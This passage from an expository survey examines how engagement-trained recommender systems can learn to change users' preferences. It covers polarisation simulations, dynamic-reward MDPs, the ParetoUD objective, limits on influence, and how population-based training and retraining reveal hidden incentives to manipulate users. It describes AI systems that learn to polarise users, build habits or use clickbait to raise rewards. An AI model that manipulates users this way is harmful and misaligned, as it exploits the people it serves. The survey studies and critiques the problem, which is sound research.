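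The result depends on that rule, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call greatly simplified. It makes tampering unusually easy because a recommendation polarises the user whether or not they click on it, the effect never fades, and nobody leaves the platform after a run of articles they dislike. The rule also conflicts with some of the models in the previous section. Under mere exposure, showing right-wing articles to a left-wing user would make the user like such articles more, so the second phase would undermine the third. A feed could still gain from changing people under that model by showing them more of what they already liked, without losing clicks first.

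Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with whichever source has earned the most per article. The crude policy earned a similar total reward. They consider this a further reason for concern, because repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy even though another policy did almost as well. The result can also be read as reassuring, because if the advantage is small, a platform would lose little by giving up the strategy, and a real system learning from noisy data might never find it.

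However, the alternative policy also polarised users. Ten random recommendations include about three right-wing articles on average, so a left-wing user becomes more partisan by accident, and the policy then benefits. A cleaner comparison would follow the definition of exploitation by training the same algorithm on users whose preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer exploitation from the three phases. This inference is reasonable, because if users' tastes were fixed, there would be little reason to spend a quarter of the episode showing them articles they rarely click.

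The simulation shows that a system rewarded only for clicks can learn to polarise users as a means to more clicks. It contains no evidence about how often this happens on real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, longer episodes, more varied sources, and users whose interests also change for outside reasons. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extends the idea to a platform that deliberately rewards its system for shifting users' political beliefs. In that simulation, content can pull users' opinions closer or push them away, and users can leave. Sparr, too, says the work is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

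Kasirzadeh and Evans recommend significant caution in deploying these systems. They also suggest combining several models, each representing a group with a stake in the recommendations, such as users, content creators and society. Every model except the one representing users would plan ahead with reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans hope this would keep the benefits of planning without letting the system learn user tampering. But if the model representing content creators were rewarded for views, its recommendations could still affect its later rewards by changing users' interests. Whether the combination removed the incentive to change users would depend on what each planning model was rewarded for.

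## Which of a changing user's preferences the system should serve

The simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users earned one point per click, regardless of what those users came to want. Instead of rewarding clicks, a company could try to build a feed that gives people what they want. But if the feed can change what they want, the company must still choose which preferences to serve: those the user has today, those they will have next year, or those they would have had without the app.

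### One reward function for each cognitive state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP so that it can represent this choice. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- a set S of states of the outside world;
- a set Θ of *cognitive states*, where a cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and moods;
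- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which describe how the world and the person change together after an action;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state.

An ordinary MDP gives each step one score, while a DR-MDP scores it from the perspective of every cognitive state the person could be in, including those they are not in at the time. People do have opinions of this kind. For example, someone sober can say whether a friend should give them back their car keys later in the evening, and may answer differently after drinking.

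In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The two Bobs score each step as follows:

| Who is judging | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he came to believe it, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing it. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state if it earns the highest total reward when that state's reward function scores every step. The optimal policy for natural Bob is never to influence him, and for influenced Bob it is always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when, as here, no single policy is optimal with respect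 to every cognitive state the person could reach.

### Three ways to judge the same three steps

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. *Real-time* evaluation scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he gives the first −100, but it changes him, and he gives each of the next two 100. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for doing nothing. Influencing Bob therefore scores lower than doing nothing over one or two steps, but higher over three or more.

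*Initial* evaluation scores every step by Bob's preferences on the first day. Showing him three conspiracy theories earns −300 and inaction earns 30, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the totals are 300 and −300, and the system keeps him one. *Final* evaluation scores every step by the preferences Bob has at the end. Influencing him earns 300, because by then he approves of it, while leaving him alone earns only 30. Influence scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

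Reinforcement learning recommenders use real-time evaluation, usually without anyone having chosen it. The reward for a recommendation is a click or some minutes of viewing, and only the user as they are at that moment can supply it. Natural Bob cannot object to next year's feed by declining to click on it, because his preferences will have changed by then. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence between these recommenders and real-time evaluation is approximate, since it depends on treating engagement as the user's evaluation and assuming that the recorded history reveals enough about the user's cognitive state.

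A defender of real-time evaluation could reply that, if the scores are right, Bob gains more than he loses, so the system should influence him. This assumes a common scale on which influenced Bob's 100 cancels natural Bob's −100, and philosophers and economists dispute whether one exists. Both Bobs would also have a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could protect himself by claiming that the first step is worth −1,000, influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and this would continue without end.

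Real-time evaluation can even override a preference that a person holds both before and after being influenced. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 under real-time evaluation, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second policy scores highest, although neither self wants it, because the influenced self gives higher scores to both actions. A feed would likewise raise its score by making its users easier to please.

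### Why adding the user to the state does not settle the question

Moving θ into the ordinary state does not avoid the problem. The pair (s, θ) contains what the model needs to predict the next step, so the result is a proper Markov model with a single reward function that takes θ as one of its inputs. But someone still has to choose the reward for the step on which Bob changes, which he would rate −100 before the change and 100 after it. The most natural choice is to use his preferences from before the change, which is the same as real-time evaluation.

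Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, for any rule that scores complete histories of actions and cognitive states, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The MDP's state records the whole history, and its reward is zero until the last step, when the agent receives the history's score. Every answer to whose evaluation counts therefore has a matching MDP, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one answer over another.

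The payoffs do not determine which preferences the system should serve either. Diana has an AI personal trainer. When she is tired and scrolling on the sofa, she does not want it to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the feed should leave Bob alone cannot get both results from a rule based only on those scores and transitions. A fuller description might distinguish the cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people.

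In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the click reward is fixed and the user belongs wholly to the transition function. In a DR-MDP, the user is still part of the transitions, because actions change θ, but also supplies the reward. The same change in a user therefore affects how the environment responds in the first model and how actions are rewarded in the second.

The fixed click reward is closer to what the software computes, and it is enough to show that an incentive exists. Unlike the DR-MDP, however, it cannot represent natural Bob's objection, because his opinion of the feed counts only when he clicks. But the DR-MDP needs data that no log contains, such as natural Bob's verdict on the feed he would see as a conspiracy theorist.

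### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, testing them on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In this example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does not write. An AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10.

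In the table, r(t, θ) is the score a person in cognitive state θ gives step t. The sums run over all steps, and each formula stands for its average over chance events. Bob starts in his natural state, and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | What the policy maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ), with θₜ the state at step t | Influence, from three steps | Leave alone |
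| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ_H), with θ_H the state at the end | Influence | Push until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ₀), with θ₀ the state at the start | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(t, θ), averaged over the states likely at step t under inaction | Leave alone | Push |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that leave θ to develop as under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |
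| Myopic reward | r(t, θₜ) for the current step only | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*), with θ* a state the designer picks | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: every possible self does at least as well as under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

**Initial reward** can give an agent a reason to change a person, even though its appeal is that ignoring the changed person's opinion should remove any such reason. Derek's ambitious self values a life of poetry, so the assistant gets him to write. Writing turns him into someone who hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him, at a reward of −10 a step by his new preferences. Initial reward sets no limit on how miserable the later self can be. It can also lock preferences in. If a system learns its reward from Bob when he already believes in conspiracies, and he later drifts back to his natural state,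 its best policy is to convert him again. Periodic retraining may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

**Final reward** draws on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. Its weakness is that the agent can choose which preferences the user will have when looking back. In Derek's case, the best policy under this objective pushes him to write and stops at the last step, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because the rater judges a reply after reading it and the reply can affect the judgement.

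**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system. A later section explains how researchers estimate these preferences. An agent trained this way cannot help someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and it still pushes Derek, whose ambition would survive without interference. **Constrained real-time reward** forbids any departure from that natural development. This rules out all influence, including teaching and therapy, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

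**Myopic reward** stops the agent from planning for the person's future reactions. It protects natural Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories from the first step, but not Derek, whose ambitious self likes the first push. **Privileged reward** asks the designer to name the right judge, perhaps the person as they would be if calm and fully informed. This works if the designer chooses well, but deciding which self should judge was the original problem. The designer can easily choose badly, because ambitious Derek looks like a sensible judge and choosing him repeats the failure of initial reward.

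Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone regardless of which preferences the designer uses to judge the outcome. Diana also stays on the sofa under both.

### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD combines two conditions. The first is *unambiguous desirability*, the "UD" in the name. Write EU_θ(π) for the total that a person in cognitive state θ would expect to award if policy π ran from beginning to end. The policy passes if

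EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

so that no self the person could become would rather the system had done nothing. Inaction always passes, because it ties with itself. The second condition, Pareto efficiency, therefore rules out any policy if another one that also passes is better for at least one self and worse for none.

This test permits action in the case of Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Suppose that Taylor's present self, the possible future cook and the possible future teacher each score the options, using invented numbers. All three give 0 to staying stuck. The present self gives 5 to either career, the cook gives 10 to cooking and 2 to teaching, and the teacher gives 2 to cooking and 10 to teaching. The case is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about what is best. But all three selves prefer either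 career to staying stuck, so both careers pass and inaction fails the second condition. The assistant may encourage either career. Carroll and colleagues leave the choice between them open and suggest that methods from voting theory could help. The calculation doesn't compare one self's scores with another's, so it avoids the dispute over a common scale.

In Bob's case, the same rule forbids every policy except inaction. Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction 30, and each conspiracy theory lowers his total by 110, so no policy that ever influences Bob can pass. Influenced Bob gives inaction −300 and would gain 200 from every conspiracy theory, but his wishes cannot outweigh natural Bob's veto. In general, if even one possible self prefers inaction to every other policy, inaction is the only policy allowed. Carroll and colleagues say that in such a case it may be worth asking whether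 to build the system at all.

Giving every self a user could become a veto over the system's actions is especially awkward for recommenders. If a feed could turn a user into an enthusiast for any of a thousand subjects, it would need the approval of each of those possible enthusiasts, so the more influence a system has, the less it may do. A recommender also has to show something, so "inaction" means whatever default the designer picks.

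### Help without an optimum

The difficulty is much older than recommenders. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Parfit considered whether a person could evaluate a whole life from no particular point in time. He concluded that this is impossible in practice, because people always judge at some moment, with the aims they have then. Parfit's present-aim theory holds that a person should act on present aims without giving special weight to future ones. This is close to using initial reward, recalculated at each step.

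L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge that manipulates people's preferences could pass this test, because they may approve of the result only because they were manipulated, as Bob is delighted after being influenced. He suggested requiring their approval both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends that requirement to many steps and many possible selves.

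How a preference changed may matter as much as who approves of the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines how people's judgements about allocating kidneys shift over time, distinguishes changes an AI should follow from changes it might ignore. An AI has more reason to follow a later judgement if it reflects a well-formed preference than if the person did not consider all the information. But a reward function records only the person's answers, so it cannot distinguish identical changes that have different causes.

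Carroll and colleagues think there may be no correct definition of the optimum when preferences change, but they don't conclude that this makes it impossible to help someone whose preferences are changing. People help friends, pupils and patients in generally acceptable ways without a theory of which of their changing preferences to serve. Similarly, people still hold elections even though voting theorists have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement. AI assistants might therefore make acceptable trade-offs too.

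The reply is fair but incomplete, because a friend does not search through millions of possible conversations for the one that scores highest. A system trained to maximise a score will exploit whatever its designers failed to specify, so they would have to write down the standard of acceptability, most likely as limits on what the system may do to a person.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits of this kind. They object that ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend inaction in practice. They also describe inaction as always satisfying it, which is true only of the first condition, as Taylor's case shows. In their framework, a system may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

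- *Inner coherence* limits how far the system sets a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person may be at the end, looking back.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase factual error in the beliefs on which preferences depend.
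- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The bounded-influence constraint has two parts. If Δ(t) is the distance between the average preference at step t under the system and under the baseline, then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Suppose a user's preference for very short clips would stay at 0.30 under the baseline, but the feed raises it to 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42 over three steps. The gaps from the baseline are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, which add up to 0.24. With a total budget of B = 0.25 and a per-step cap of δ_max = 0.10, the feed stays within the budget but exceeds the cap at the third step.

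The formula limits the user's distance from the baseline, however slowly the user got there, although Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change. In this example the speed was constant, at 0.04 per step. A lasting change also keeps using up the budget after the user stops moving. If the appetite stayed at 0.42, the fourth step would add another 0.12 and exceed B. And because the formula compares averages, it would measure no influence from a feed that pushed half its users to the left and half equally far to the right, unless the platform applied the constraint to each group or user separately.

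Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as final reward, because once influenced, Bob looks back with satisfaction. Epistemic integrity does better because it forbids the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, assuming the theories are false, but allows it to get Diana off the sofa. It can distinguish the two cases, despite their identical payoffs, because Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately from preferences. But it applies only to factual error, so it does not protect against a feed that gives someone a taste for gambling without telling them anything untrue.

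Kanwal and Tran accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline when, for example, a person is already heading towards addiction, and that the right baseline for a teaching system may be a human tutor. They leave open which baseline to use, how to measure preferences and how large the limits should be, and they test none of the constraints on people or in simulation.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

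People also care about what they come to want. A user might be glad to acquire a taste for opera but appalled to acquire one for celebrity gossip, even if they would enjoy either once they had it. In a DR-MDP, the reward functions score actions and states of the world but not changes in the user's cognitive state, so such wishes count only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward function score these changes too, so that Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist could count directly.

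The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires second-order desires. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that cannot reveal them. Someone who stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, find it eye-catching but a waste of time, be watching out of hatred, or have looked away to talk to a spouse. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case and is likely to show more videos like it.

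There is evidence that many people wish they wanted less of what they consume. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, with no reward for doing so, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

Another approach is to look for regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, gives criteria for telling distorted values from genuine development. Signs of distortion include a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position by the AI or resenting having deferred to it. The user must also connect the regret to the AI's influence. These criteria are workable and avoid blaming the system for every change of mind, but they can detect only influence that wore off, so they miss users who were influenced and have no regrets.

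Brown's main remedy is to ask users what they want to see, through surveys, a choice of feeds from outside providers, or recommenders that users can talk to. People can be good at predicting their own reactions. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings, a person's guess about a particular film predicted their later rating better than all the machine signals combined. But most requests for a guess went unanswered, and predicting a rating is easier than deciding what kind of person to become. Kanwal and Tran also point to research showing that people often construct preferences while answering, so the wording of a question can affect the preference it is meant to record.

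Asking users in advance what they want also misses wishes they have yet to discover. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the apps had shown her only what she asked for, she would probably never have seen them. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which group has tastes like theirs and ask whether they want more of the same. The explanation has to be accurate, because a user might see such material only because of the neighbourhood they live in, and could draw a false conclusion about who they are.

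## How planning horizon and retraining affect the incentive

A feed that learns from clicks, viewing time and purchases may gain by changing a user, depending on how many steps of reward it optimizes for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user likes comedy and a feed showing comedy earns 0.3 clicks a step. If the feed shows bicycle-repair videos instead, the first three earn only 0.1 clicks each, but they give the user a taste for the subject, and bicycle repair then earns 0.6 clicks a step.

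| Steps that count | Clicks from serving comedy | Clicks from shifting the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The shift gets 0.2 fewer clicks than comedy on each of the first three steps, or 0.6 fewer in all. It then gets 0.3 more per step, so the totals are equal after two more steps. Discounting works much like a shorter horizon. If the feed counts every future step with discount factor γ, multiplying each total by 1 − γ gives 0.3 for comedy and 0.1 + 0.5γ³ for the shift. The shift is better only if γ is above about 0.74.

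### What a longer horizon changes

Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent influence on users, while others have suggested long ones. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that trains on two-step episodes can never show one user three bicycle videos and record what happens next, so it cannot learn that strategy. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. With four steps, the feed has time to complete the shift, but would earn 0.9 clicks by doing so and 1.2 otherwise. From six steps on, the shift earns more.

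Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second effect for "2-reward" models, a simple class of their dynamic-reward MDPs. The person has two possible cognitive states, every action has a certain outcome, and one action that the system can reach changes the person permanently. Write r̄ for the average reward per step over an unlimited number of steps, with each step scored by the person's preferences at the time. The condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

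r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the change, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person. The condition means that the system can earn more reward per step from the changed person than it could by leaving the person alone. If it holds, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the reward given up to make the change is fixed, while the advantage grows with every further step. In the bicycle example, the difference in reward per step is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

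The theorem does not give the minimum horizon, and real people can change back. It also applies only to undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the bicycle feed would not gain from the shift, however long it ran.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include the later losses that influence causes. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. Suppose an accurate headline gets 0.3 clicks and a misleading one gets 0.4, but a disappointed user trusts the feed less and gives it only 0.1 clicks at the next step. A myopic feed shows the misleading headline. A feed that maximizes clicks over two steps shows the accurate one, because that yields 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 clicks, while the misleading one yields 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

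A one-step horizon is therefore not automatically safe. This is consistent with the earlier result that myopic training removes the control incentive on later states. The user still loses trust in the myopic feed, but the feed gains nothing from that loss, which is a side effect of getting the click. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence more broadly. Under their definition, one exists whenever every optimal policy changes how the person develops compared with inaction, even if the change is a side effect.

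If a feed counts rewards only up to a fixed point, such as the end of a session, it can gain by making the last headline misleading, even if it plans over a long horizon, because the resulting loss of reward comes after that point. A feed that plans two steps ahead at every step avoids this incentive.

Platforms have recorded reversals of this kind. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, describes several. Facebook removed some quality controls, including the one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three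 months. The workshop's participants considered such reversals rare but expected them in a few areas, including changes to content quality.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could let a system discover habit-forming recommendations, whose rewards take longer to arrive. Some influence increases total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence gives more total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer cannot rule it out simply by moving the horizon in one direction.

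### Two tests for hidden incentives

A designer who chooses a short horizon still has to make sure the system behaves as if it had one. Krueger and colleagues studied how a system can fail to do so. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. In a recommender, the mix of users or a given user's interests may shift. Such shifts can be harmless or even the purpose of a system, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

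In the bicycle feed, the incentive to shift the user exists at any planning horizon, because the shift would raise total clicks. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive *hidden* rather than revealed, so that the system never learns to shift the user, however long it trains. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple problems, which they call unit tests, to check whether myopic training does this.

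In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will always be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now, so a learner that optimizes only current accuracy should never do it.

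The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, and its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect at every step, for an average reward of −0.5, although constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperating is like showing the first bicycle video, because the agent gives up reward now to improve its position later. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because the designer wanted it to ignore later rewards.

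### How selection restores a longer horizon

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At a fixed interval of training steps, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its current reward or error, but many populations now failed the tests, especially large ones with short intervals. A learner that happened to cooperate improved its own later rewards, which made the outer loop more likely to copy it.

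A longer time scale does not fully explain the result, because population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that selection also favors cooperation because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so its current reward tends to be high.

To isolate this second mechanism, they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for −0.5. Its reward estimates for the two moves can then stay almost equal. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

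This failure was persistent, but it occurred only when the experimenters gave the agent an artificial memory of having defected and started it in the cooperative state. It appeared in 10 of 30 runs overall. Without that preparation, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect the problem in a typical system.

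### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Two things then change:

- **Loyalty:** Users of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.
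- **Interest:** Their interest in the top article's subject rises, whether or not they clicked on it.

The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the user population, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without an outer loop. The outer loop copied the most accurate learners every 10 steps.

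With selection, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests drifted faster, and interests changed more overall. Because a more accurate recommender might change its users more even without selection, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, and with less drift at low accuracy. They infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

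That inference is plausible, but learners under selection reached high accuracy sooner, so they may have spent more of each run at high accuracy while their users kept drifting. That extra time may explain some of the extra drift. The results also held only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the user base changed faster than interests did. The simulation also guarantees drift, because showing an article always raises interest in its subject. The experiment therefore shows that selecting for accuracy can speed up and enlarge a drift that already exists.

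### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. With 20 learners and 20 copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment therefore passes the benefit to a competitor, and selection no longer favours such learners.

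In the unit tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift, and it made learning harder for recommenders without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to the copies' user populations diverging over time, so that a learner that had adapted to one was badly prepared for the next.

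A platform that draws new random groups of users for every experiment does something similar by accident, because each new version serves users whose tastes earlier versions helped to shape. The rotation is much slower, though, because a version keeps the same users throughout a two-week test and can benefit from any change it causes in them.

### Selection on real platforms

Ordinary product testing can work like population-based training only if a version of the recommender stays with the same users long enough to change them, its score reflects that change, and the company builds on the winning version. A/B tests can meet all three conditions. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months.

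Short tests favour some kinds of influence over others. In a test that ended before the fifth step, the bicycle shift would do badly because it loses clicks at first, but a version that strengthens a taste the user already has could do well. Short tests also miss slow effects. According to the workshop's participants, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a new algorithm has not yet changed the mix of users when its test begins, so measures of recommendation quality and of users leaving can give opposite results.

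Some companies now let software run the selection. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent at Meta that adjusts a live video recommender every three days. The agent decides how many candidate videos each source may contribute, and keeps or reverses its last change after reviewing the measured effect. After several cycles, viewing sessions had risen by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a similar system for online sales, which raised the value of sales by 4.8 per cent in five rounds over 8 days, compared with 2.7 per cent for human experts in ten rounds over 14 days.

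The Meta agent is a real outer loop, and its interval is much shorter than the weeks engineers usually need to make such a change. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, shorter intervals made failure more likely. But the agent adjusts only a few settings and keeps a record of only three cycles, or nine days. If a change improved results a month later, the agent could easily attribute the gain to a different setting.

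Tuning on long-term outcomes lets the loop favour settings for their later effects on users. Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) describes choosing settings through live tests that may each take a week or longer, using the results so far to decide which settings to try next. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) combines quick tests with long-running ones so that engineers can tune for long-term outcomes. If the outcome is retention, the loop can favour settings that build a habit, even when the ranking model itself is optimised only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues note, however, that population-based training has more control than Bayesian optimisation, because it copies everything a learner has learned, many times during training.

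### Retraining on long-term measures

Periodic retraining can lengthen the horizon without any competition between versions. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts a long-term measure, such as viewing time over the whole session, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. The measure depends on what the recommender shows later, so retraining on new data teaches it the value of each video given its own current behaviour. It still looks myopic, because it never plans a sequence.

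Suppose the bicycle feed predicts clicks over the next ten steps. It mostly shows comedy, but by chance some users have already seen one or two bicycle videos.

1. In the first round of training, the logs show that a third bicycle video leads to 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.5 clicks, compared with 3.0 for comedy. The feed learns to show the third video to anyone who has seen two. A first or second one, followed by comedy, brings only 0.1 + 9 × 0.3 = 2.8, so other users continue to get comedy.
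2. The next logs come from a feed that follows a second bicycle video with a third. A second video now leads to 0.1 + 0.1 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.0 clicks, so the feed learns to show that one too.
3. In the third round, a first bicycle video leads to 4.5 clicks, and the feed starts the whole sequence with users who have seen none.

Retraining has built up a three-step plan, last step first, although the feed only ever picked the option with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that this procedure is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, and that with accurate enough predictions it converges on the best long-term policy. They suggest treating the longest period the measure covers as the system's effective horizon. If the feed predicted clicks over only four steps, it would compare 0.9 with 1.2 in the third round and not start new users on the plan. Retraining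 a system such as OneRec-V2, whose reward covers only the response to the current video, would not extend its horizon in this way.

Meta has deployed one round of this procedure in a system that uses auctions to choose recommendations. In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) estimated how many later conversions, such as purchases or subscriptions, would follow each recommendation under the existing policy. They then shifted the auction towards recommendations with higher estimates, and conversions rose significantly in a six-week test. They note that repeated rounds lead to an optimal policy in a finite problem, but they ran only one round because the company wanted to stay close to the existing auction.

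Carroll and colleagues caution that their argument simplifies what happens in practice. Long-term predictions are hard to make accurately, users and catalogues change between rounds, and platforms filter and reorder the results. They say nobody has studied how much these complications limit a system's ability to influence users.

The evidence for outer loops on real platforms is therefore indirect. Simulations and proofs show that selection and retraining can restore a long-term incentive, and companies do select and retrain on engagement. The claim that this has led real recommenders to change their users' tastes rests on how closely company practice resembles the processes in those simulations and proofs. Azhar and colleagues measured sessions and watch time, and Xu and colleagues measured conversions, so their gains could have come from better matching, changes in users, or both. After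 a test ends, a platform could begin to separate these explanations by showing the test and control groups the same random selection of videos. If the groups still responded differently, the tested version would have changed its users.

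## Objectives that remove or penalise influence on preferences

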